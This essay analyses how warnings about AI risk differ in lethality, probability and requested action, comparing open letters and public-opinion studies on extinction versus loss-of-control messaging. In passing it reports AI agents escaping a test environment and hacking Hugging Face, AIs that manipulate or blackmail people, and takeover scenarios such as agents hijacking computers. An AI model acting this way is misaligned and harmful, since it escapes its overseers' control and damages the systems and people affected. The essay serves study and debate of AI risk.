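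A speaker can make any one of these changes without the others, so two warnings that are both milder than MIRI's can have little in common.

### A lower probability

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had helped train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and explained why in a thread on X that drew tens of millions of views. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Coxon describes an outcome as lethal as the one in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book and adds a deadline, but he writes "could" where they write "will".

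The word "could" might mean a 1% chance or a 60% chance. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that Coxon was correct and estimated the chance at over 10% within ten years. Scripps News' *'Gambling with our lives'* reported his estimate as *under* 10%, although International Business Times quotes his post as ">10%". He and Coxon also said that current models can't cause extinction. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote in a post that appears in LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) that developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad.

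In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence warning that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent scientists in the field, along with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, though *Statement on AI Extinction*, a LessWrong post announcing the warning, notes that nobody from Meta's leadership did.

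The sentence gives no probability. People who put the chance of extinction at 1% and people who put it at 95% can both sign it, since even a 1% chance that everyone dies is worth reducing. It also commits its signatories to very little. A "global priority" doesn't require a law, a deadline or a slowdown, so the heads of AI companies could sign it and keep building AI.

The 2023 extinction statement's organisers mainly wanted to make the subject easier to discuss. They wrote in a preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that "doomerism" had peaked in 2023 and 2024, often in exaggerated language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction", and that attention had then shifted from real threats to AI's opportunities (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He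 had signed the statement himself, but calling extinction a risk worth reducing is consistent with disliking the way others talk about it.

### A less lethal outcome

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute in October 2025, lists extinction as one concern among several. Its preamble mentions "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment", lost freedoms and control, national security, and finally "even potential human extinction". The preamble reports that people have these concerns but doesn't say how likely any of the outcomes is. The numbered statement below it sets out what the signatories want done and doesn't describe any dangers.

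This wording let people sign for different reasons. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counts five Nobel laureates and describes the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. One supporter quoted in The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* cited a significant chance of extinction. Prince Harry wrote that AI should serve humanity and not replace it, which a person could believe without expecting anyone to die.

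*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which employees of AI companies signed in July, doesn't mention death. The signatories write that AI could help create a dramatically better future, "but that outcome is not guaranteed". Their companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and the signatories see "a real risk" that progress will then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They don't describe what such systems might do to people.

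Soares went through the letter clause by clause and called it "softpedaling". He said the opening was a strange way to report that experts disagree about whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or over 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, the authorities would close it at once, and it would look bad if they began a joint statement by promising better commutes. He also complained that readers may take the letter's phrase "emerging risks" to mean today's models breaking out of test environments, while a signatory may mean self-replicating factories that cover the continents and crush humanity.

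In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reproduces this criticism and agrees that the phrase is ambiguous. He thinks its drafters made it ambiguous on purpose, and were right to, because people could then sign without endorsing a particular view of the danger. Suppose a thousand employees put the chance of extinction anywhere between 1% and 90%. They can all sign a text only if the person at 1% accepts it. Soares is right that the public learns very little from such a text about what the person at 90% fears, but far fewer people would have joined that person in signing a stronger one.

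People could also lose their influence without any sudden takeover. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, raised this possibility in *An Alien Mind*, a September 2026 essay. According to Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail*, he wants to make sure that the move to more powerful AI doesn't reduce human agency, and he warns that unchecked progress could leave people behind. He also fears an extreme concentration of power if a few people with powerful computers can do work that used to take thousands of experts. Those experts could lose their jobs and then their bargaining power, even if the AIs kept following instructions. Pachocki also worries about AIs that manipulate or blackmail people, so gradual loss is only part of his warning.

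A gradual process isn't necessarily a gentle one, as the mass starvation in Critch and Tsimerman's story illustrates.

People who warn of a less lethal outcome can also be more confident about it. Extinction always brings disempowerment, so nobody can consistently think extinction is more likely than disempowerment. In his statement on joining OpenAI's board, for example, Christiano was milder than MIRI about deaths but very firm about the loss of control.

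### A more modest request

The Future of Life Institute's signatories describe the danger more mildly than those of the 2023 sentence, but they ask for far more. They "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and controllably, along with "strong public buy-in". The prohibition would remain in force until both conditions were met, and would be permanent if scientists never agreed. The supporter in The Daily Beast therefore understated it by calling it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", just a demand for adequate safety measures.

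Signatures passed 15,000 on the day of the launch, according to Future of Life Institute (2025), and the Center for AI Safety later counted more than 50,000. The companies continued their work, and nearly a year after the launch, Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He suggested a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

The employee statement *Pacing the Frontier* asks for very little by comparison. It calls on the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but leaves open whether anyone should use them. People who doubted that a slowdown would help could therefore sign it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* mentions Danny Sawyer of Google, who thinks deliberate pacing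 could do more harm than good but prefers a planned approach to a panicked one.

The letter began with more than 1,100 signatures and reached nearly 1,400. Amodei and several of his co-founders signed, as did Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta's AI laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Mowshowitz reproduces a rough count, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, which suggests that about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed by 28 July, compared with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

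The letter's effect is hard to judge because it appeared about a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the breach rattled Altman and made OpenAI pause its training. He then said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to prepare. The hack might have led him to say this even without the letter.

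In September, Amodei (2026) took up the letter's phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He now wanted more than the option to slow down, and wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. The harms he names are loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption. His most concrete example is a disaster very different from everyone dying. In 6–12 months, he writes, a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

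Amodei's reasons also show that people can change what they ask for without changing how bad they think the outcome would be. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about dangerous models from the weak ones of that time. He compares studying those weak models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models behave badly in ways that researchers can learn from, so he thinks an extra year or two would now be worthwhile.

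Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis supported the essay, and Altman promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI as well. Governments were less receptive. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development. But at the end of September, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says the accord advocates steps similar to his evaluators. By November, Amodei was proposing legislation with "speed limits" on AI that improves itself. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and he wrote that the right choices can make the risks "very small". thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues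 for it.

### Mild words from worried people

The table lists the main warnings from the most lethal outcome to the least.

| Warning | Outcome | How likely | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2024 | Everyone dies | "Will" | Worldwide shutdown of the most advanced development |
| Coxon, September 2026 | Everyone dies | "Could", by the end of the decade | Possibly a temporary ban on improving models |
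| Center for AI Safety, 2023 | Extinction | A "risk" | Make it a global priority |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Anything from lost jobs to extinction | "Concerns" | Prohibition until there is scientific consensus and public support |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | AI that people can't understand or control | "A real risk" | Tools for slowing down later |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Lost control, misuse and economic disruption | "Serious" risks | Slower progress, evaluators and coordination |

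Milder warnings don't always come with weaker requests. The 2023 signatories warn of extinction and ask for almost nothing, while the Future of Life Institute's signatories include much milder harms in their warning but want a prohibition. Amodei also asks for more than the employees' letter does.

The wording of a joint text also doesn't reliably show how worried its signatories are. Amodei signed a text that used the word "extinction" in 2023 and a milder letter that used the phrase "not guaranteed" in 2026. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, signed the same letter and then wrote in his own words that the world is in "a deadly race" and that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". Coxon claims that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press but express fear in private. This is only one person's account, and nobody can check what his colleagues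 told him in private, but Hubinger and Marks, who still work at Anthropic, publicly backed him.

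## Would people care less about losing control than about dying?

Some people who fear an AI takeover worry that a milder warning would sound less urgent. Listeners may be more willing to put off the problem if they hear that humans will lose control of their future and many will die than if they hear that everyone will die.

In his Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt says it "probably shouldn't alter your actions much" whether you expect a takeover to kill 25% of people or 90%, or think it has a 10% or a 90% chance of causing extinction. Humans would lose power in every case, and the long-run future would probably be much worse than it could have been. He says this holds on typical worldviews, but people who worry about losing urgency are thinking of listeners who don't care much about the long-run future.

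Christiano took a similar position in the comments on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. He called a 50% chance that misaligned AI kills everyone "practically as alarming" as a 95% chance. He also thought letting AIs take over would probably be an irreversible mistake even if billions of people didn't die.

A commenter found this very puzzling, since 95% is almost twice 50% and should be almost twice as alarming. The commenter worried even more about what listeners would imagine in the other half of cases. Christiano had written at length about AIs that might be slightly kind, so a reader could conclude that people who survived a takeover would live long, happy lives in a small utopia. The commenter argued that to a typical person who thinks mainly about themselves, this "probably seems almost as good as not losing that control in the first place".

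The commenter was predicting how typical people would react and did not share their view. The commenter thought life after a takeover could be much worse than most people would assume, so a message that gives a 50% chance of death without describing the other outcomes isn't alarming enough.

Christiano replied that he had mentioned the loss of control in the same sentence as the 50%. He guessed that "no control over the future, 50% you die" is about 70% as alarming as the same message with 90%. He thought that even if it were only half as alarming, the difference would matter much less than whether people believe a takeover could happen at all.

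### What one person stands to lose

A calculation shows when the two forecasts should feel different. Let *e* be the chance that a takeover kills everyone, and *s* the value a person places on life under AI rule, where 1 is a normal life and 0 is no better than being dead. Someone with *s* = 0.9 would accept up to a 10% chance of dying to avoid living under AI rule.

If AIs take over, this person dies with probability *e* and loses a whole life, which counts as 1. Otherwise they survive, and they lose only the difference between a normal life and life under AI rule, which is 1 − *s*. Their expected loss is therefore:

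loss = *e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *s*)

The table compares a 95% chance of extinction with a 25% chance.

| Value of life under AI rule | Loss if *e* = 0.95 | Loss if *e* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| *s* = 0.9 (almost as good as a normal life) | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| *s* = 0.5 (half as good) | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| *s* = 0 (no better than death) | 1 | 1 |
| *s* = −0.5 (worse than death) | 1.03 | 1.38 |

Someone who expects a comfortable life under AI rule would lose only about a third as much under the milder forecast as under the other, so the commenter's worry is reasonable for them. But someone who cares most that humans control the long-run future has an *s* near 0, because a takeover destroys what they value whether or not they survive it. Their loss is close to 1 under both forecasts. Greenblatt is close to this position, since he cares mostly about the long-run future.

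The formula also helps explain why Christiano and the commenter disagreed. It makes a 50% chance of death 70% as bad as a 90% chance if *s* is about 0.7. The commenter's expectation that 95% should be almost twice as alarming as 50% matches an *s* of 1, meaning only death counts as a loss. Neither of them did this calculation, but Christiano's guess makes sense if people would mind living under AI rule a fair amount.

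The example ignores takeovers that kill many people but not everyone. A selfish listener should care about their own chance of dying, which is about 51% on Greenblatt's figures, rather than 25%. With *s* = 0.9, that raises the loss from 0.33 to 0.56. Telling people that "humanity will probably survive" therefore makes his forecast sound much milder to an individual than it is. "You would have about an even chance of dying" fits his numbers equally well.

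The example also assumes that a takeover happens. For someone with *s* = 0.9 who thinks there is a 10% chance of one, the expected loss is about 0.1 lives under the deadlier forecast and 0.03 under the milder one. Lowering that chance to one in a thousand makes both figures a hundred times smaller, while the difference in lethality changes the result by a factor of only three. Christiano is therefore right that, for most listeners, it matters more whether they believe in the danger at all.

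### When the difference could change a decision

Another participant in the discussion thought alarm doesn't rise in proportion to risk. If their house had a 30% chance of flooding this week, they would take precautions, but they wouldn't do twice as much if the chance doubled. On this view, the important question is whether a risk is large enough to deal with.

That argument works well for precautions that require little sacrifice. It works less well for those that require a lot, such as moving house, because the chance of a flood could then determine whether the precaution is worthwhile. Similarly, either forecast is frightening enough to justify letting outside inspectors into AI companies, but a long ban on superintelligence would require people to give up much more, including any medicine such a system might invent.

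The commenter who disagreed with Christiano argued that a 50% chance of death might not seem so bad to a selfish person compared with stopping AI development indefinitely, since most people alive today might die of old age if it stopped. Suppose a woman of 70 cares only about how long she lives. She expects 15 more years if nobody builds a superintelligence. If somebody does, she expects it to take over, but she thinks an AI that spared people would keep her healthy for another 200 years.

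If a takeover has a 95% chance of killing everyone, she can expect 10 more years on average (5% of 200), so she should support a ban. If the chance is 25%, she can expect 150 years and should want companies to hurry. Her *s* is about 13 because life under AI rule would give her over 13 times as many years as she would otherwise have.

Probably few people expect an AI that has just overthrown humanity to give them an extra two centuries of life. But the example shows that Greenblatt's claim can be false for someone who is both selfish and hopeful, and it is hard to know how many such people there are.

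A third participant suggested that a 50% chance of death would motivate people more than a 90% chance, arguing that at 90% people can do little to improve their odds. That may be true of efforts to make a takeover less deadly, but it isn't true of efforts to prevent one. Cutting the chance of a takeover by ten percentage points cuts the chance of extinction by 9.5 points if a takeover has a 95% chance of causing extinction, but by only 2.5 points if it has a 25% chance. Expecting a takeover to be deadlier therefore gives people more reason to prevent it, unless it also convinces them that prevention is hopeless.

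### Would life under AI rule be any good?

A high value of *s* is at least possible. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a future in which humans remain numerous and materially prosperous but permanently lose any meaningful influence over where civilisation is heading. A person in this future could still enjoy a pleasant life.

Christiano warns against assuming that survivors would live like this. A slightly kind AI could have other wishes that outweigh its kindness, and an AI that kept people alive as part of a bargain wouldn't need to care whether they were happy. So he doesn't expect the chance that most people survive to match the chance that an AI is slightly kind.

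Some people might rather die than live under a misaligned AI. The commenter who feared that an AI might enjoy cruelty would rather die and rely on copies of themselves that might exist elsewhere in the multiverse. They said they were very confused about how to think about this, and most people would find no comfort in copies. But a person can fear captivity or torture more than death without any theory about the multiverse.

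For someone with a negative *s*, the milder forecast is worse because it leaves more people alive to suffer, so "everyone dies" would understate the danger. Even a small chance of terrible treatment could matter a great deal. Suppose nine in ten survivors have lives worth 0.9, while the tenth has a life worth −5. The average is 0.31. With a 25% chance of extinction, the expected loss is then 0.77, more than twice the 0.33 in the table.

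Christiano doubted that extreme suffering belonged in a warning about misaligned AI. He didn't think misaligned AI was responsible for most of the risk of such suffering in the future, and he wasn't even sure that a takeover would increase that risk. He also saw little reason for an AI to become spiteful, since spite wouldn't help it during training. The commenter who had called the 50% message not alarming enough replied that spite might develop if companies trained AIs to compete with one another or tried to teach them a sense of justice.

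This commenter also wanted speakers to mention extreme suffering even if it was just as likely under AIs that shared human aims. Otherwise people might think that half of all takeovers lead to small utopias, and that an AI that shared human aims could only do better. This is a good reason to describe honestly how bad survival might be, but not to claim that nobody would survive.

### People who don't mind sharing control

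Some people aren't much troubled by humans giving up control, for reasons that aren't selfish. Barnett writes in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that he is "pretty happy" to bring unaligned AIs into the legal system and give them some control of the future. He compares this with giving control to human children who don't share all his values. He thinks that favouring human values over those of AIs is largely arbitrary from an impartial point of view.

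Barnett, one of the founders of Mechanize, is talking about AIs that receive some power lawfully, not AIs that seize all of it. His remarks still show that the words "loss of control" won't alarm everyone, even among people who think hard about the distant future, though they don't show that he would accept a violent takeover.

Christiano attributes a related view to the economist Robin Hanson and the computer scientist Rich Sutton. In his summary, humans would prefer a universe that follows human wishes, but they shouldn't sacrifice a huge amount for it or enslave AIs forever, since people today benefit from their ancestors having let values change, sometimes in ways those ancestors would have disliked.

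Soares agrees with part of this. In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, he says he would consider it a win if strange artificial minds filled the future and had their own kind of fun. He objects to a takeover because he expects the AIs to make the future "bleak and desolate", with no fun or wonder for anyone. That prediction might worry someone like Barnett more than the loss of human control itself. A warning about disempowerment is likely to persuade such people more if it describes what the AIs would do with their power.

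### Do people think extinction is uniquely bad?

The arguments so far are guesses about what people care about. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested part of the question by adapting a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst:

- no catastrophe
- a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population
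- a catastrophe that immediately kills 100%

Participants who put the three outcomes in that order then judged whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% dead and 100% dead. Parfit thought that most people would choose the first difference. He chose the second, because people could recover from a catastrophe that left survivors, while extinction would end the human future. Schubert and colleagues counted participants as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they also chose the second.

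In a British sample, only 50 of 213 people (23%) found extinction uniquely bad. The researchers gave other participants different versions of the question, then repeated the whole experiment in the United States. The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad in each version.

| Version | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23% | 19% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras instead of people | 44% | 35% |
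| People become unable to have children instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Humanity has a wonderful future unless it goes extinct | 77% | 67% |

The rise from the standard version was statistically significant in every case except the sterilisation version in the United States. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims' immediate suffering and death, and tend not to think about the long-term consequences unless someone mentions them.

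This result is encouraging for a speaker who wants to replace "everyone will die" with "most people will die". About four in five people in the standard version thought the difference between no catastrophe and one killing 80% was greater than the difference between that catastrophe and extinction. Their answer implies that they consider the deaths of 80% of people more than half as bad as extinction, so the milder claim would still describe most of what they think is bad about everyone dying.

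The result is less encouraging for a speaker who wants to say that humans will lose control but that few will die. If people mostly judge a catastrophe by its victims, one with few victims may not seem very bad. The experiment can't settle this, because its survivors are free to rebuild, while humanity couldn't recover from a permanent takeover. The version with the reminder even states explicitly that recovery is possible.

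The version with the wonderful future suggests a possible remedy, since people cared much more about losing the future when they read about a world without war, crime or depression. A speaker could describe what a free humanity might achieve, then explain that a takeover would prevent it. This could backfire if listeners thought AI rulers might provide the same kind of world. Nobody in the experiment had to choose between a utopia controlled by humans and one controlled by AIs.

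Schubert and colleagues also tested people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. In the standard version, 24 of these 28 people (86%) found extinction uniquely bad, a far higher share than among the public. Oxford students fell in between, at 37%. The exact 86% figure doesn't mean much, because the group was tiny and the researchers recruited it through an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups. But the gap between this group and the public is so large that campaigners' own feelings aren't a reliable guide to what will seem urgent to everyone else.

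### Do the odds affect people's priorities?

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports three surveys of people in the United States and China. It did not repeat the comparison between 80% and 100% of people dying. Across the surveys, 66–70% of people said extinction within the next 100 years would be bad, compared with 78% in an earlier American sample surveyed by Schubert and colleagues. Another 21–27% said it would be neither good nor bad. Even a warning that everyone will die therefore describes an outcome that a sizeable minority doesn't call bad.

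How highly people prioritized preventing extinction also depended heavily on how the question was asked. When Americans considered extinction by itself, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. When another American sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes.

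The median American thought extinction had a 5% chance of happening this century, but said it would need a 30% chance to become the top priority. If people used such a threshold, the lethality of a takeover could matter a lot. Suppose someone believes a takeover has a 40% chance of happening this century. The chance of extinction from it is 38% if a takeover has a 95% chance of killing everyone, which is above the threshold, but only 10% if it has a 25% chance of doing so.

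But people don't seem to set their priorities this way. Coleman and colleagues asked 1,000 Americans how likely human extinction would have to be to become the top priority. Half were first asked the same question about the death of everyone in a city of a million. Comparing the two disasters led them to set a lower threshold for extinction, with a median of 9.5%, compared with 20% for the others. But both groups gave extinction about the same priority over issues such as healthcare and education.

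In another experiment, some participants spent 10–15 minutes learning to multiply the chance of a disaster by the harm it would do. They were also taught that even an unlikely risk can deserve priority if the stakes are high enough. The lesson had no effect on the priority they gave to extinction, but it made them think extinction less likely, with a median estimate of 5% instead of 12%. The researchers suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed.

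That makes it harder to create urgency with numbers, but it also suggests that a speaker might lose little by giving a lower number. This evidence is indirect, because none of the participants read competing forecasts about an AI takeover. They answered questions about extinction from any cause, with AI as one example among several.

### Measuring the fear of losing control

Surveys about AI often cover loss of control without having people compare it with death. Participants in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) rated how strongly they agreed with statements of concern about humans losing control to AI. Their answers can show how worried people are, but not whether they would consider losing control less bad than dying.

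Other surveys combine the two outcomes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, using a question adapted from a 2023 survey of AI researchers about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer before the event was 40–60% among the audience and 5% among the researchers, though people who choose to attend such an event aren't typical. The word "similarly" also implies that disempowerment is comparable to extinction, so the question doesn't test whether people would find disempowerment less urgent.

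A better survey could describe life under AI rule in some detail, then ask people for the largest risk of death they would accept to avoid it. Someone who would accept at most a 10% risk has an *s* of 0.9, and someone who would accept up to a 90% risk has an *s* of 0.1. The survey should use several descriptions, because people may feel very differently about a life that resembles a comfortable retirement, a zoo or a prison.

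## Which warning moves the public most?

Two recent studies compared how much different warnings about AI make people want to act, and warnings of extinction came last in both. Warnings about lost jobs, harm to children and damage to the environment did better. Neither study shows whether campaigners would persuade more people by saying that humans will lose control than by saying that everyone will die.

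### Eighteen messages

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to do something about AI, such as signing a petition or contacting their local representative. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk. The other two authors work for the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations.

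The researchers wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They kept the messages similar in length so that length wouldn't affect the results. On 20 and 21 October 2025, each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. The researchers then weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election.

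Researchers call this method maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each respondent sees 60 messages in total, so each of the 18 appears three or four times, alongside different messages. A message scores well if people often pick it as the best of the four and rarely as the worst. A score of zero means they pick it as best and worst about equally often. The method forces people to choose, whereas in an ordinary survey they can rate every message highly.

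Messages about jobs had the highest average score, and those about children also did very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. Respondents were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk had the lowest average score.

Each theme had only three messages, so one unpopular message could pull its average down sharply. The mental health theme included "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Respondents disliked it so much that removing it raises the theme's average to zero. The three existential messages may also have been poor examples of their kind. But Trippenbach and colleagues compared tactics, such as stressing a risk, citing a consensus or telling a story, and found that the theme mattered more than the tactic. That makes it less likely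 that existential risk came last because of clumsy wording alone.

Existential risk ranked worst or second worst of the six themes in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The paper's abstract therefore overstates the result by calling it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". People over 65 responded most strongly to messages about jobs and children, and those aged 25 to 34 to messages about inequality. The weapons messages appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

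More basically, MaxDiff only ranks messages against each other. Suppose a woman would rate the four messages in a question 9, 8, 7 and 6 out of ten for how convincing they are, and a man would rate the same messages 4, 3, 2 and 1. Both rank extinction last, so they would give the same answers, although the extinction message persuades her and not him. A warning that comes last may therefore still persuade people, just less than the others do.

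The respondents were also predicting their own behaviour and did not have to act on their answers. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with political action. Many thought it was up to them to retrain. The highest-scoring theme might therefore produce fewer letters to Congress than its score suggests.

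The researchers are advocates, but they have no obvious wish to see the extinction message fail. They take the risk seriously and say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. However, they present the test as validation of a strategy they recommend on other grounds, so the finding would be more convincing if other researchers got a similar result.

### A trial in Britain

The Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. Participants read about harms from AI, and the researchers measured their willingness to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by a technology entrepreneur, gives these scores:

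| Harm | Willingness to act |
|---|---|
| Environmental harm | 100 |
| Lost jobs | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

Extinction came last again, in a different country and with a different method, which makes the result much harder to attribute to three badly written sentences. But jobs, which came first in the American study, came well behind the environment, a theme that Trippenbach and colleagues didn't test. Environmental warnings also seemed effective in an online experiment by the economist Brodeur, where negative messages about AI's energy use raised support for regulation. It made little difference whether the messages came from a scientist or a journalist.

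The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the researchers scaled the index to the highest-scoring warning. If so, the 14 for extinction doesn't mean that 14% of people were willing to act. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence of commitment than a stated intention. But we can't tell from this overall figure whether people who read about extinction signed less often than the rest.

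The Social Change Lab's funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, appears to describe the plan for this trial, with eight groups of participants. If the researchers kept to eight, each group had about 430 people. With about a quarter of people signing, comparing two groups of that size would reliably detect a difference of about nine percentage points but often miss a smaller one.

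The most frightening warning may not be the one that makes people act. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports Social Change Lab research in which autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. According to the forum post, job loss is the first AI harm people mention in many surveys, yet it scored only 58 for willingness to act.

The post also compares real campaigns. PauseAI, which campaigns on the risk of extinction, drew about 300 people to its biggest protest, in London in February 2026. Around the same time, a petition against a single data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures, and the project did not go ahead. This is weak evidence about which message moves people more, because signing a petition takes much less time than attending a protest, and the town's residents had a specific project to stop.

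Extinction warnings may work better on politicians than on the public. According to the same post, a three-person team at ControlAI used these warnings to persuade more than a hundred parliamentarians from different parties to publicly back AI safety measures.

### Can a frightening warning change minds?

Even the lowest-ranked warning is probably better than none, though a ranking alone can't show this. In experiments with 10,800 Americans and Britons, Hoes and Gilardi found that reading about existential risk from AI made people more concerned about catastrophe.

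A much smaller study, *Effective AI Outreach*, points the same way. In this pilot, 100 people read short explanations of the dangers of AI. After one three-minute text about superintelligence, 52% said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% said they were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. Participants judged for themselves how far their minds had changed, just after reading a text clearly meant to worry them, and the effect may have faded within days.

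Stories about less extreme harms also raise concern. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Each participant read a story about one risk, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or AI-designed chemical weapons. The story either followed a single victim or gave statistics. Every story increased concern.

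*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* recommends vivid stories, ideally with an identifiable victim. This advice is hard to follow in a warning about extinction, because all eight billion people would be victims and no individual stands out. The piece also suggests describing a takeover in ways that are easier to imagine, such as a group of AIs that earn money, use it to rent more computers and grow into a population of billions.

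Another way to make a catastrophe believable is to point to something that has already happened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show how they feel about each part of a message as they hear it. Engagious held separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

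In the first round, participants heard that they should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Between the rounds, the full story of how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face came out. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the hack, and it reports that the change had "a sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the hack, and many were horrified. Earlier groups had thought talk of such dangers was fearmongering, but the dangers now seemed real to participants.

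This wasn't a controlled experiment, because Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds. For example, it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, and it acknowledged that the danger sounds like science fiction. Any of these changes could have helped. Focus groups are also too small to measure how common a reaction is among the public.

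Still, the result suggests that a warning's place in an argument matters. The script covered present problems first, such as lost jobs and harm to children, then the story of Hugging Face, then future catastrophes, including AI as a threat in its own right, and finally proposed regulations. A respondent in a MaxDiff survey reads a single sentence about extinction with no argument before it. A claim that does badly in that format could still do well after several minutes of explanation.

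Expert opinion might also make an extreme danger more believable, but the evidence is mixed. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which messages about a scientific consensus increased support for AI. Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about jobs and children gained less from appeals to consensus than from describing a tangible risk. A campaigner who says everyone will die also can't honestly claim a consensus, because experts disagree widely about the odds.

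### Agreement and priority

People can agree with a warning and still care much more about other issues. Pollsters use "salience" to mean how important an issue seems to people compared with others. The public's response to the 2023 extinction statement shows how far agreement and salience can differ.

According to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 59% of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 26% disagreed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the same wording in a July 2023 poll, but only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024. The students were not typical of the country, so the gap doesn't show that support fell.

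Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 American adults in April 2023, a month before the statement came out, and estimated that 72% worried little or not at all in their daily lives about negative effects of AI. Only 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42% for nuclear war. About 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years, and 22% thought so within 50 years.

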